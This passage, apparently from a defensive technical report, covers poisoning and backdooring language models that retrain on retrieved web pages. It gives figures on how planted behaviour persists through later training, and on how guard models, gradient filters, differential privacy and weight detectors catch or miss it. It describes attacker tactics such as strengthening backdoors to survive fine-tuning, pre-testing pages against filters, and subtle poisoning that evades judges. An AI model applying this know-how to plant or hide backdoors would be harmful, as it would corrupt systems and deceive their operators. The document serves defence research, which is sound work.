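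The attack success rate can't show this difference once it reaches 100%. If one model gives the harmful action a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.999999, both would usually produce it on all 100 prompts in a test. An operator running a marker test should therefore record the probability the model gives the marker action, as well as how often the action appears.

Some attackers can also make a backdoor more likely to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model further before release to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with clean training. This raised attack success from 20% to 74% after fine-tuning, and from 20% to 76% after reinforcement learning. The attacker in that experiment controls the model's weights, which the author of a web page does not. An author might still test pages on a public copy of an open-weights model and publish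 those whose effects lasted longest, but no experiment here tests that.

### How quickly the effect fades

Souly and colleagues used three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data to teach a model to switch to German after a trigger. All three backdoors reached nearly 100% attack success, then faded slowly and at different rates during clean pretraining. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, the researchers could not say which feature of the poisoning caused the difference. An early measurement may therefore not show an operator which backdoor will last longer.

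In one experiment, researchers poisoned Llama 3.1 8B at the beginning of fine-tuning, then trained it on 100,000 clean examples. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Data aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these examples cut attack success below 30%. They could choose these examples because they knew the backdoor made the model answer in German. An operator who doesn't know what a page has taught the model can't write examples that contradict it.

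Methods that prevent a model from forgetting useful skills can also preserve a backdoor. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to judge whether reviews were positive, planting a backdoor in that task that was designed to last. They then trained the model on programming and mathematics. With ordinary training, attack success fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. Mixing in some clean reviews (data replay) restored accuracy to 88% but also kept attack success at 100%. Freezing part of the model had the same effect on the backdoor. An operator who adds replay should therefore repeat the persistence test, because the backdoor may no longer fade at the rate measured earlier.

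Even a very low success rate may rise again with further training. A simpler backdoor in the same model had its success rate fall from 100% to 4% after training on clean reviews, then rise to 17% after the later training on programming, mathematics and replayed reviews.

### Occasional and repeated attacks

Fading helps most when the attacks stop. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) analyze mathematically how occasional poisoning differs from repeated poisoning. They study models that learn a series of tasks while a penalty limits how far each update can move the weights. The attacker aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, so applying the theory to backdoors or single false claims is an inference.

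Suppose the attacker poisons K of T updates. Hu and Duan propose a defence that compares consecutive updates and discards both when the change looks suspicious. For a linear model, they prove that the remaining error is at most on the order of

K² / (εT)

where ε is the accepted chance of a false alarm on clean data. If K stays fixed, doubling the number of updates halves this bound, and the error eventually approaches zero. If the attacker instead poisons a constant share c of the updates, then K = cT and the bound becomes c²T/ε, which grows with time and guarantees nothing.

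Hu and Duan also prove that no method of the kind they study can guarantee recovery from frequent attacks that keep pushing the model in one direction. The defender can't tell such a push from a real change in the data. If the history site and several others give 1931 as the bridge's opening year every week, they look much like sites that have all accepted a correction. Frequent errors of limited size are easier to handle when they don't favour any direction, because they tend to cancel out, as they might if each page gave a different wrong year.

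In experiments on image classifiers, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and their method detected every attack. On one of the two datasets, test accuracy stayed stable during the attacks, so it didn't reveal them. Replaying clean examples from earlier tasks helped against these occasional attacks but did worse than the penalty methods against frequent ones. This benefit is consistent with Cui and colleagues' result, because replay moves a model back towards its earlier behavior, which helps if the poison is new but can hurt if that behavior already includes the poison.

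A model under repeated attack may eventually break down visibly, but too late to give useful warning. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that kept training on poisoned text first gave false answers with coherent explanations. Later, typically after about 1,000 steps, their writing became repetitive and confused, but the false answers remained.

### Forgetting in the weekly example

In the earlier example, an attacker supplies 40 poisoned pages a week, and the attack needs 250. Let r be the share of the accumulated effect that survives each week. The total after n weeks, in units of freshly trained pages, is

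Sₙ = r·Sₙ₋₁ + 40

which levels off at 40/(1 − r). If 80% survives each week, the total levels off at 200 and never reaches 250. If 90% survives, it levels off at 400 and passes 250 in the tenth week. The break-even point of 84% lies between these values, so a fairly small error in measuring r can change the conclusion.

Real forgetting may not follow this pattern, called geometric decay. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of clean training reduced attack success by about the same number of percentage points. In the last column below, the effect of each page follows a similar pattern, with 90% assumed to remain after one week, 80% after two, 70% after four and 60% after eight.

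| Week | Nothing forgotten | 80% survives each week | 90% survives each week | Logarithmic forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 280 | 158 | 209 | 218 |
| 10 | 400 | 179 | 261 | 290 |
| 26 | 1,040 | 199 | 374 | 605 |
| 52 | 2,080 | 200 | 398 | 996 |

The last two columns both assume that a page loses 10% of its effect in the first week. A one-week test couldn't distinguish them, but after a year one total is two and a half times the other. The marker test therefore measures at increasing intervals for as long as the behaviour is visible. All the columns also assume that the effects of different pages are additive, which may not be true near a threshold.

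An operator can't read r directly from the marker's success rate, because that rate doesn't rise in proportion to the number of marker pages. The operator can instead train several copies on different numbers of pages and record each copy's success rate. If, after a week, a copy trained on 200 marker pages succeeds as often as a fresh copy trained on 160, about 80% of the effect has survived. If the success rate is stuck at 0% or 100%, the operator can use the probability the model assigns to the marker action instead.

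### When the model supplies more of the same text

A changed model might help to replace what it forgets. Some self-adapting systems train on text that the model wrote or on sessions that it recorded. The model may also write its own search queries, and an update could lead it to search in ways that return more pages like the poisoned ones. Suppose each page's worth of effect leads the system to train on another g poisoned pages a week. The formula becomes

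Sₙ = (r + g)·Sₙ₋₁ + 40

With r = 0.8 and g = 0.1, the total levels off at 400 instead of 200. With g = 0.2, the loop replaces everything the model forgets, so the total rises by 40 every week and stays at the level it has reached if the attacker stops. These values are invented. The little evidence available suggests that g is often close to zero when a model simply writes text.

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) examined training text written by poisoned models. Less than 0.1% of it contained the poisoned content, even when 40% of the original training data was poisoned. The attacker did not control the questions used to generate the text, so those questions rarely brought out the planted behaviour. The paper also presents an attack designed to spread through model-written text, so the low figure applies only to ordinary attacks.

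A self-adapting retrieval system could give an attacker more influence because anyone who uses the service can ask questions that bring out the behaviour, and an agent collecting sessions may keep encountering the trigger on the same page. If each trained agent collected data for the next one, environment poisoning could then perpetuate itself. Counting visible poison may also miss some of the effect, since models in Draganov and colleagues' experiment picked up a preference from answers that never mentioned its target.

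To measure g, an operator has to separate what the new text carries from what the weights already hold. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studies bias in models trained on their own output, has a design that would suit a marker test. In each round, the latest model writes new training text, which replaces the old text. One version continues training the latest model, and the other restarts each time from the model trained only on human text. If a marker survives the restarts, the model-written text must be carrying it. If it survives only when training continues from the latest weights, the weights are probably preserving it.

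No one appears to have published a measurement of the search loop. An operator could give the original and updated models the same tasks and the same fixed search index, then count how many marker pages each retrieves in a week's worth of queries. Dividing the difference by the size of the effect in the updated model, measured in marker pages, estimates g for retrieval. The index should contain marker pages that neither model has trained on, because an attacker can keep publishing new ones.

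## Screening text before the model trains on it

Later training removes planted behaviour slowly and unreliably, so an operator has good reason to keep poisoned text out of the update. The operator can admit only chosen sources, remove text that looks like an instruction, classify each sample, rewrite samples, or train only on independently verified outcomes. These defences have to predict how a text will affect the weights, unlike defences that act when a model reads a page, and each discards some useful text.

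No one appears to have published a test of these filters against an attack on a system that trains on retrieved web pages. The evidence comes from related settings, mostly fine-tuning on fixed datasets and on recorded agent sessions.

### Choosing the sources

Restricting sources is the only option that doesn't depend on recognising poisoned text, because a page from an unlisted site never enters training, whatever it contains. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, though they warn that nobody can guarantee clean data.

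Screening mainly limits what the model learns about recent events and obscure subjects. For example, a local history site may have the only page about a particular bridge. But the loss may be smaller than it seems, since TTARAG gained far more accuracy from training on biomedical articles than on open-web pages. An operator could therefore train only on a curated collection and use other pages only in the context window.

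The list should depend on who can write the text, which a domain name doesn't reliably show. A respected newspaper's site may carry readers' comments, and a tool run by the operator may return a customer's message or a stranger's product review.

Reducing the influence of anonymous text on training is a compromise. If the operator multiplies the loss on such pages by 0.1, an attacker's 40 pages a week change the model's weights roughly as much as four pages at full loss would. The model also learns about a tenth as much from pages by honest anonymous authors.

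### Removing text that looks like instructions

A filter that deletes commands addressed to a model should catch crude planted instructions, but not false claims like the one on the bridge page. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CleanBase* that such detectors became much less effective when attackers reworded their instructions or left them out. The filter may also remove useful text, since manuals, recipes and articles about AI security are full of instructions.

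In recorded sessions, deleting only the instruction could make the attack worse. Suppose an agent read ordinary content o and a planted instruction j, then took the harmful action a. Training on the full record teaches the model to take the action after reading both. If a filter deletes j and leaves a in place, the loss becomes

−log P(a | o)

and the model learns to take the harmful action on ordinary pages, with no instruction present. This follows from the loss, though nobody appears to have tested it. An operator who finds a planted instruction in a session should discard the whole session, or at least every action after that point.

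### Guard models and poisoned sessions

Guard models are classifiers trained to flag harmful text in another model's inputs or outputs. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them on the sessions from their environment poisoning experiment. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each one caught and the share of clean samples it flagged by mistake.

| Guard model | WebArena: caught | WebArena: false alarms | τ-Bench: caught | τ-Bench: false alarms |
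|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard's result on WebArena is the only good one, and it probably depended on the planted instruction being visible in the record. When the researchers poisoned the WebArena data directly with a harmless-looking trigger, AprielGuard caught 3.2% of the poisoned samples. The best guard in that test caught 7.5% and also flagged 9.3% of the clean data.

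On WebArena, the attack produced 1,242 poisoned samples. A filter that catches 69.3% of them leaves about 381 (the paper gives 372, which would fit a rate of 70%). In the direct poisoning experiments, 225 samples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave a 99% attack success rate. Since 381 is between these numbers, the remaining samples would probably have some effect, but its size is hard to predict. A filter would have to catch 82% to leave fewer than 225.

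On τ-Bench, screening that catches 20.8% of 200 poisoned samples leaves about 158, and 100 had been enough for the attack to succeed 97% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the attack would survive screening. They inferred this from the earlier thresholds, which came from a different trigger, and did not train a student on the filtered data.

Their scoring may also understate what GPT-OSS-Safeguard would remove in practice. The researchers counted a flag as correct only if it marked the message containing the planted text. An operator who discards every session with any flag would remove more of the poisoned sessions, because the guard often flagged addresses and card numbers, which are normal in a shop's customer service. If it flags customer details as often in poisoned sessions as in clean ones, only about 79 of the 200 poisoned sessions would remain.

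That number is close to the 80 samples that gave a success rate of about 1%, so judging by count, the filter might stop the attack. But the filter would also discard half of the clean data, so the poisoned share would fall only from 5% to 4%, still above the 2.5% at which the attack nearly always worked. An operator testing a filter should therefore report both how many poisoned samples remain and what share of the remaining data they make up.

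### When every sample looks harmless

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that standard safety filters can often stop openly malicious training samples. Draganov and colleagues confirmed this for several known attacks before testing their own. A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies caught every sample containing an inserted trigger word, with no false alarms. A language model judge also caught them all, but it wrongly flagged 6% of the clean samples. In another test, a judge that knew the attacker's code removed all 1,035 samples with encoded answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

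Judging samples one at a time can miss harm that lies in a pattern across many of them. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a harmless turn of phrase appears in 50% of clean answers and 52% of poisoned ones. If a single answer is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, a reviewer who checks it for the phrase can correctly guess which it is at most 51% of the time. Across 5,000 poisoned answers, the phrase appears about 2,600 times instead of 2,500, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. But an investigator still has to know which phrase to count, because about two in every thousand irrelevant phrases would show an excess that large by chance. The model can learn the pattern without anyone identifying the phrase, because the gradient adds up the small effects of all 5,000 answers.

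Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything other than numbers. A copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists often came to prefer the same animal. The lists contained no reference to the animal for a filter that reads for meaning to find.

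Subliminal learning depends heavily on the training setup, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of different ranks, where the rank determines how many weights an adapter has. Qwen2.5 7B named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank-32 rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter, but many self-adapting systems use adapters, so their operators can't rely on that result.

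Phantom Transfer, the attack by Draganov and colleagues that planted preferences through short answers, is harder to filter because it also works between different kinds of model. The researchers told a judge exactly how the attack worked, named its target, and gave examples of what to look for, but the judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned samples, depending on the target. Averaged over two GPT-4.1 models and four targets, the models named the attacker's target as their favourite 51% of the time after the judge's filtering, compared with 58% after the researchers instead removed a random 10% of the data. Models trained on clean answers almost never did so.

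The attack also survived four methods that compare samples with one another by looking for clusters or outliers in numerical representations of the text. A classifier trained on real poisoned samples stopped the attack for one target, Stalin, but not for the other three. That may be because the pro-Stalin answers were less subtle. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that a fondness for "forging ahead" and crushing dissent was noticeable in them. The researchers say that, for the attack in general, they can't point to the poison in the data even when they know the target.

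The main Phantom Transfer datasets were entirely poisoned, and the attack depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. Someone who controls only a few web pages could not easily reach that share. The risk is greater for an operator that buys a large set of model-written text from one supplier, or trains on rewrites from a model that someone else has influenced.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) also found that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

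### Rewriting the text

Having another model rewrite each page should remove hidden text, exact trigger strings and unusual wording. Rewriting keeps most of the subject matter, so it loses less useful data than deleting the page, although it can drop details and introduce errors. Graf and colleagues found that it also tends to keep false claims.

Draganov and colleagues had a model paraphrase every answer in their poisoned datasets. One list of easily forgotten party supplies went from "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." to "Bags of ice. Trash bags. Extension cords." The paraphrase removed the British term but kept the items and the terse style.

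The researchers call the reductions from their strongest defences marginal, but their results for paraphrasing are somewhat better than that. Across the same eight combinations of model and target, the average attack success rate fell from 58% to 36%. It fell in seven combinations and rose in one, from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing is therefore worth testing as a partial defence, but an operator can't assume that paraphrased text is clean.

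A model that rewrites web pages before training also reads the malicious ones, so it may follow a planted instruction or copy it into the new version. An operator should give this model no tools and screen both its input and its output.

### Training only on verified outcomes

Some training data can be checked independently. A program can run code against tests, or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. Training only on work that passes should exclude wrong answers, but it also excludes everything that cannot be checked this way, including most statements on web pages.

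A check misses attacks that don't affect what it measures. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a poisoned agent session can pass a test of whether the task was completed. Khattar and colleagues tried a filter for test-time reinforcement learning that rewarded only numeric majority answers, but prompts that combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem got past it on both Qwen models tested.

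The filter checked only the form of the answer, so the bridge's wrong opening year would pass because it is also a number. An operator could require independent sources to agree on such claims, but there may not be two independent sources for an obscure bridge.

In agent sessions, the harmful action may be easier to recognise than the text that caused it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands against an approved list before they run, because any attack, whatever its trigger, has to end in a command. An operator could apply the same check to recorded sessions before training on them. In Boisvert and colleagues' main experiments, the agent sent data to an outside server, so discarding every session that contacted an unapproved address would probably have removed most of the poisoned sessions that the guard models missed. This check would not catch a leak through an approved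 channel, such as the company's own email. Nobody appears to have tested it as a training filter.

### Filters based on gradients

Several defences published in 2026 have produced better results by examining how a sample would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient of each sample for the model's output layer and break it into its 16 strongest directions. If σⱼ is the strength of direction j, then

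pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ,  H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln 16

The score H is 0 when one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned samples had higher scores. The researchers suggest this is because each poisoned sample trains the model on both the normal task and the link between a trigger and a response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The filter plots the scores of the whole dataset and discards samples above the dip between the low and high groups.

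The filter was tested against four backdoor attacks on four question-answering datasets, with a tenth of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50% to 99.5% of the time. The filter caught every poisoned sample, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. On one dataset, WebQA, the published scores imply that it also discarded 8% to 10% of the clean samples. Another filter missed about a tenth of the poisoned samples there, and the attacks still failed, so a filter doesn't always have to catch every poisoned sample to stop an attack.

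The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample on a model with 7 billion weights. Screening 20,000 pages would therefore take 7 to 17 minutes, though full web pages are longer than the questions in the test. A more serious limitation is that every attack in the test taught the model to add the same misleading link after a trigger. A page that gives the wrong year for a bridge has no trigger and would probably produce an ordinary gradient, so the method could miss it.

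Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for samples whose gradients resemble those of unsafe answers. They cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen by their gradients, raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. To make the comparison cheap enough for large datasets, they compress each layer's gradient into two short vectors, u and v. The similarity between a training sample and an unsafe answer is

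s = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

where u′ and v′ belong to the unsafe answer and the sum runs over the layers in the last four blocks of the network.

The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end processors. They removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack then made each model comply with harmful requests.

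| Model | All data | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge, which rated the safety of each text's content, made almost no difference. The gradient filter helped all three models and mostly preserved their other abilities, although it discarded nearly 188,000 examples. Nobody had planted poison in this dataset, so the result shows that gradients can identify ordinary data that weakens refusals. To use the method against an attack, an operator needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. These are available for harmful answers in general, but not for a false claim the operator hasn't discovered.

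### Filters that look for similar pages

Jin and colleagues' CleanBase compares the documents in a collection with one another. It links each document to its nearest neighbours in meaning, then keeps only unusually close links, those whose similarity exceeds

μ + zσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the links' similarities, and z sets how strict the test is. Attackers often publish several similar pages for the same question, so CleanBase removes groups of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. This reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on the HotpotQA question set from 97% to 6%.

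That test involved retrieval without training. In retrieval, an attack can succeed with a single page, as the DenialRAG attacks did, which is too few to form a group of three. Jin and colleagues found that attackers who used fewer or less similar pages could largely avoid detection but succeeded less often. This defence may work better for training, because an attacker may need hundreds of examples to change the weights. The defence could also remove honest text, such as a news agency report that many sites republish.

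*TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering datasets of images and text, warns that a filter can remove more legitimate examples from some sources than from others and so change the composition of the data. An operator should run each filter on text known to be clean and report the share removed from each source. If a small local site loses most of its pages, the reason may be that they are written in an unusual style.

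### How much protection an imperfect filter gives

If a filter catches a share c of an attacker's pages, the attacker needs 1/(1 − c) times as many to get the same number through. At AprielGuard's catch rate of 69.3%, that is about 3.3 times. In the earlier example of 40 poisoned pages a week, about 12 would get through. If the model forgot nothing, the total would pass 250 in week 21, instead of week 7 without the filter. If 90% of the effect survived each week, the total would level off at about 123 instead of 400 and never reach 250.

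An attacker who can test pages on a similar filter will publish only those that pass, so the filter won't catch a random share of the attacker's pages. When a system trains on whatever it retrieves, a page that passes once may enter training hundreds of times. An operator can limit this by letting each page and its close copies count only once in training.

Screening therefore gives the most protection when the attacker can't easily publish more pages. An attacker would need about 130 attempts a week to replace the pages lost to a filter that removes 69.3% of them. That is easy on the open web, where one person can create any number of sites, but much harder in a collection where an editor reads each article before publication.

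## Limiting, checking and reversing weight updates

Some poisoned pages will get past any filter, so an operator also needs controls on the update itself. The operator can limit which answers an update affects and how much one page contributes to it, check the new weights before use, and undo a bad update. No one appears to have tested these controls against planted pages in a system that trains on what it retrieves. Most of the evidence comes from temporary updates on users' own examples and from adapters that other people have trained.

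### Limiting who gets the updated weights

Discarding an update after one answer gives the tightest limit, but the system has to repeat the work for each query. At TTARAG's 2.5 seconds per question, 500 queries that retrieve the same page take about 21 minutes, and the model retains nothing from them. The operator also loses evidence, because if an agent sends a suspicious email, the weights that produced it no longer exist. A log of the retrieved text, training settings and random seed would let an investigator rebuild them.

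If each document has its own adapter, a page can affect only the answers to questions that load its adapter. However, at 50 megabytes each, roughly the most that Doc-to-LoRA needed for a long document, adapters for 20,000 new pages would take up another terabyte each week. The operator could save space by making adapters only for pages that users retrieve often, but an attacker can make a page qualify by repeatedly asking questions that retrieve it.

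Keeping a separate adapter for each user spreads poisoned data across many sets of weights, but users don't benefit from what the system learned for others, and a new user starts with nothing. Suppose the 100,000 queries in the earlier example come from 5,000 users who ask 20 questions each, and each query adds one page to the training data. The malicious page would supply 500 training examples to shared weights, whereas with separate adapters those examples are divided among about 477 users, nearly all of whom get only one.

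If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the single copy of the page in an affected user's data will rarely be enough. But that copy is 5% of the user's 20 examples, while the page makes up 0.5% of the shared data. If the share matters more than the number, separate adapters could make the attack stronger for the users it reaches. An operator can check which matters more by repeating the earlier test of count against share on datasets as small as one user's.

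Operators should merge pages into shared weights last, if at all, because merging exposes every user and makes a page's effect hard to remove. Waiting several weeks first gives people time to report malicious pages, and the separate adapters can serve users in the meantime. After that, training the last trusted version on the pages that are still acceptable is safer than merging the adapters, which may still contain the effects of pages the operator has since rejected.

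### Limiting what one page can change

Fewer training steps give a page less influence, but a single step can be enough to make a model give harmful replies. Antonelli and colleagues trained Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B for one step on five harmful examples, updating all the weights. The models then gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts for 96% of requests. Qwen3 8B with an adapter reached 84%, while Llama 3 8B stayed at 2%. A step limit that protects one model may therefore not protect another.

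Using a lower-rank adapter can also make a backdoor less reliable. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to detect prompt injections and added 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set. The backdoor worked every time at ranks 16 and 32, but only 53% of the time on average at rank 8. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 95% to 97% at every rank. However, 25 examples is close to the threshold for this attack, so an attacker could probably offset the lower rank by adding more. The attack's success also depends on the base model. Five poisoned examples had no effect on a model with 1.5 billion weights but gave 58% success on one with 7 billion.

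Gradient clipping limits the size of each page's contribution. If g is the gradient from one page and C is the limit, the system replaces g with

g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes experiments in which poisoned data produced larger gradients than clean data, pointing in different directions. Clipping reduces their size, and adding random noise makes their direction matter less.

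The operator has to clip each page's gradient separately, because training software often clips only the total for a batch, which lets one page with a huge gradient dominate it. If the system splits long pages into chunks, the limit should apply to all of a page's chunks together. Clipping also slows the learning of surprising claims, which produce the largest gradients, and real news can be as surprising as a wrong opening year for a bridge. A false claim to which the model already assigns a high probability may produce a gradient too small to clip.

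Some operators mix examples of refusals into the training data to preserve the model's safety training. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning an adapter on harmless data raised a model's rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%, so operators have good reason to do this even without an attacker. The paper also notes that strong safety constraints may make the model worse at its task, while weak ones may still let harmful responses through. Refusal examples also give the model no reason to doubt false claims in the training data.

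### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training example can affect the result of training. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but it also limits what an attacker can do with a few poisoned pages. If ε is the limit for one page and an attacker supplies k pages, then

P(outcome with the pages) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome without them)

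An outcome can be anything the training might produce, such as a model that gives the wrong year for the bridge. The probability comes from the randomness in training, including the noise the system adds on purpose. The table uses ε = 0.1 and an outcome that would have a 1% chance of occurring without the attacker's pages.

| Poisoned pages | Largest possible increase | Highest possible chance of the outcome |
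|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 23 | 10 times | 10% |
| 40 | 55 times | 55% |
| 100 | 22,000 times | No limit |

The guarantee limits an attacker with ten pages to a small effect on the outcome, but it gives no protection against a hundred pages, which could in principle make the outcome certain. If the system keeps each week's update, an attacker who supplies 40 pages a week would pass a hundred in the third week.

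The bound describes the worst case. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found that real attacks achieved less than the theory allows but still succeeded with enough poisoned examples. Practical versions of the bound also allow a small probability δ that it fails, and δ grows with the number of pages too. By the standard formula, a δ of 0.00001 for one page becomes about 0.00025 for ten pages and about 20 for a hundred, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1.

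The guarantee depends on what counts as one contribution. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (Tuyls, 2020) groups all of one person's sentences together, because someone who contributes many sentences has more influence than the limit for one sentence. An operator could set a limit for each website, though one attacker can own many sites. If 500 queries retrieve the same page and the system trains on it each time, the page counts as 500 contributions.

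Differential privacy can also make a model much worse. In a test in *Forget to Flourish* (2024), models became almost unusable even with ε as high as 50. At that setting, a single example could in theory make an outcome e^50 times more likely, so the models gained no formal protection against poisoning. Tuyls's paper, however, reports a high-quality private model that started from one trained on public text. A self-adapting retrieval system also starts from a trained model, so an operator may find a setting worth using, but probably not one that gives a strong guarantee against dozens of poisoned pages.

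### Comparing the model before and after an update

Antonelli and colleagues designed a detector for the attacks they had carried out with temporary updates. It uses 100 harmful questions, each paired with the opening of a reply that agrees to help. For each pair i, the system calculates how much the update lowered the model's perplexity on the reply:

Dᵢ = perplexity before − perplexity after

It then divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation. A high score means that the updated model assigns consistently higher probability to harmful replies, so the system flags the update if the score exceeds a threshold set for that model. The detector needs only the two sets of weights, so it works even if the operator can't inspect the training text.

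The researchers tested the detector on four models, using adapters trained for five steps on either harmful or harmless examples. They set each threshold on half of the updates and tested it on the other half. The detector caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones.

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches every malicious update. Suppose a system makes 10,000 updates, ten of them malicious. A detector that catches all ten but also flags 2% of the harmless updates will raise about 200 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 21 is real.

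The 2% false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it represents one false alarm in a test of 50 harmless updates per model. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 9%, or about 900 false alarms in the example. The rate may well be different for web pages, since the harmless updates in the test came from general instructions and mathematics problems.

The effect of a false alarm depends on how long the update was meant to last. If the update was going to be discarded after use, the system can answer with the original weights instead, and about 200 users in 10,000 lose the benefit of training. If the update was meant to be kept, someone has to investigate each alarm, and 210 alarms at 15 minutes each would take more than 50 hours.

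The researchers didn't test the detector against an attacker who tries to evade it. They expect that an attacker who learns or guesses the harmful questions could evade it. A page's author can't change the training objective, but could choose pages that score low on a public model. The test questions came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, so an operator should write its own and keep them secret.

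An attacker might also spread the change over many small updates, so the operator should compare each new version with a fixed, trusted version as well as the previous one. The detector measures only compliance with harmful requests and would probably miss a wrong year for the bridge. The operator therefore also needs the tests for false claims and learned obedience described earlier.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

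Other methods examine the weights themselves. Boisvert and colleagues tried one called Watch the Weights on agents that already had a backdoor. The method subtracts the original weights from the updated ones, finds the main directions of the change, and measures how strongly the model's activity follows those directions on normal tasks. It then flags any task where this measurement falls outside the normal range.

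The method flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of clean τ-Bench tasks and 100% of clean WebArena tasks, so it barely distinguished attacks from normal use. The researchers attribute this to the data they used to define normal behavior. For τ-Bench, that data was mostly general tool use, so the method treated ordinary airline tasks as abnormal. An operator with a large record of clean sessions from its own product might get fewer false alarms, but this needs testing.

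Detectors designed for adapters have done better. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated 20 statistics from each adapter's changes to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. They trained a simple classifier on these statistics. Without running the models, it correctly labelled every adapter in its test set as backdoored or clean, for three models with two to three billion weights.

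Lelle's results suggest that such detectors may not work outside the conditions they were set up for. One weight statistic separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the model with 1.5 billion weights. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The threshold set for rank 16 detected no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

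On the larger model, the adapter's random starting values affected the statistic more than the poison did. Someone who downloads an adapter can't control those values, but an operator that trains its own adapters can use the same base model, rank and starting values every time. The operator can also train clean adapters and adapters with harmless markers to set the threshold. Weight statistics may therefore work better for a self-adapting system than for public adapters, though nobody appears to have tested this.

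Testing the model's behavior was more reliable across models. Lelle added short phrases to the model's inputs and measured how often they changed its answers. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, and the same threshold worked on the 7-billion-weight model. But one of the test's two measures failed completely on a longer trigger made of common words.

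*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (November 2026) compared the approaches directly. A language model read a one-page summary of each adapter's weight changes and flagged none of the 48 adapters with a backdoor. When it read a comparison of outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48 and one of 48 clean adapters. Part of the weight summary was empty because it covered layers that these adapters didn't change. The classifier by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used only attention layers and worked well, so the information is probably in the weights even though the summary didn't show it. The weight summary was much more useful on a different set of updates, where Gemini 4 Argon flagged 42 of 47 with a backdoor and one of 80 clean ones.

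An operator could use the output comparison to check alarms from the perplexity detector. If the same rates applied and the two tests' errors were independent, about four of the 200 false alarms would remain, along with eight or nine of the ten real ones. The operator would need to test both assumptions on its own updates before relying on them.

### Repairing an adapter without retraining it

An operator may want to repair an adapter that looks suspicious but is too useful to delete. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, with and without the adapter. In adapters with a backdoor, this difference had moved further from the original model's. The patch pushes it back while the model is answering, without changing the adapter or the base model.

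They tested five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The table shows average attack success.

| Model | No defence | More training on clean data | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
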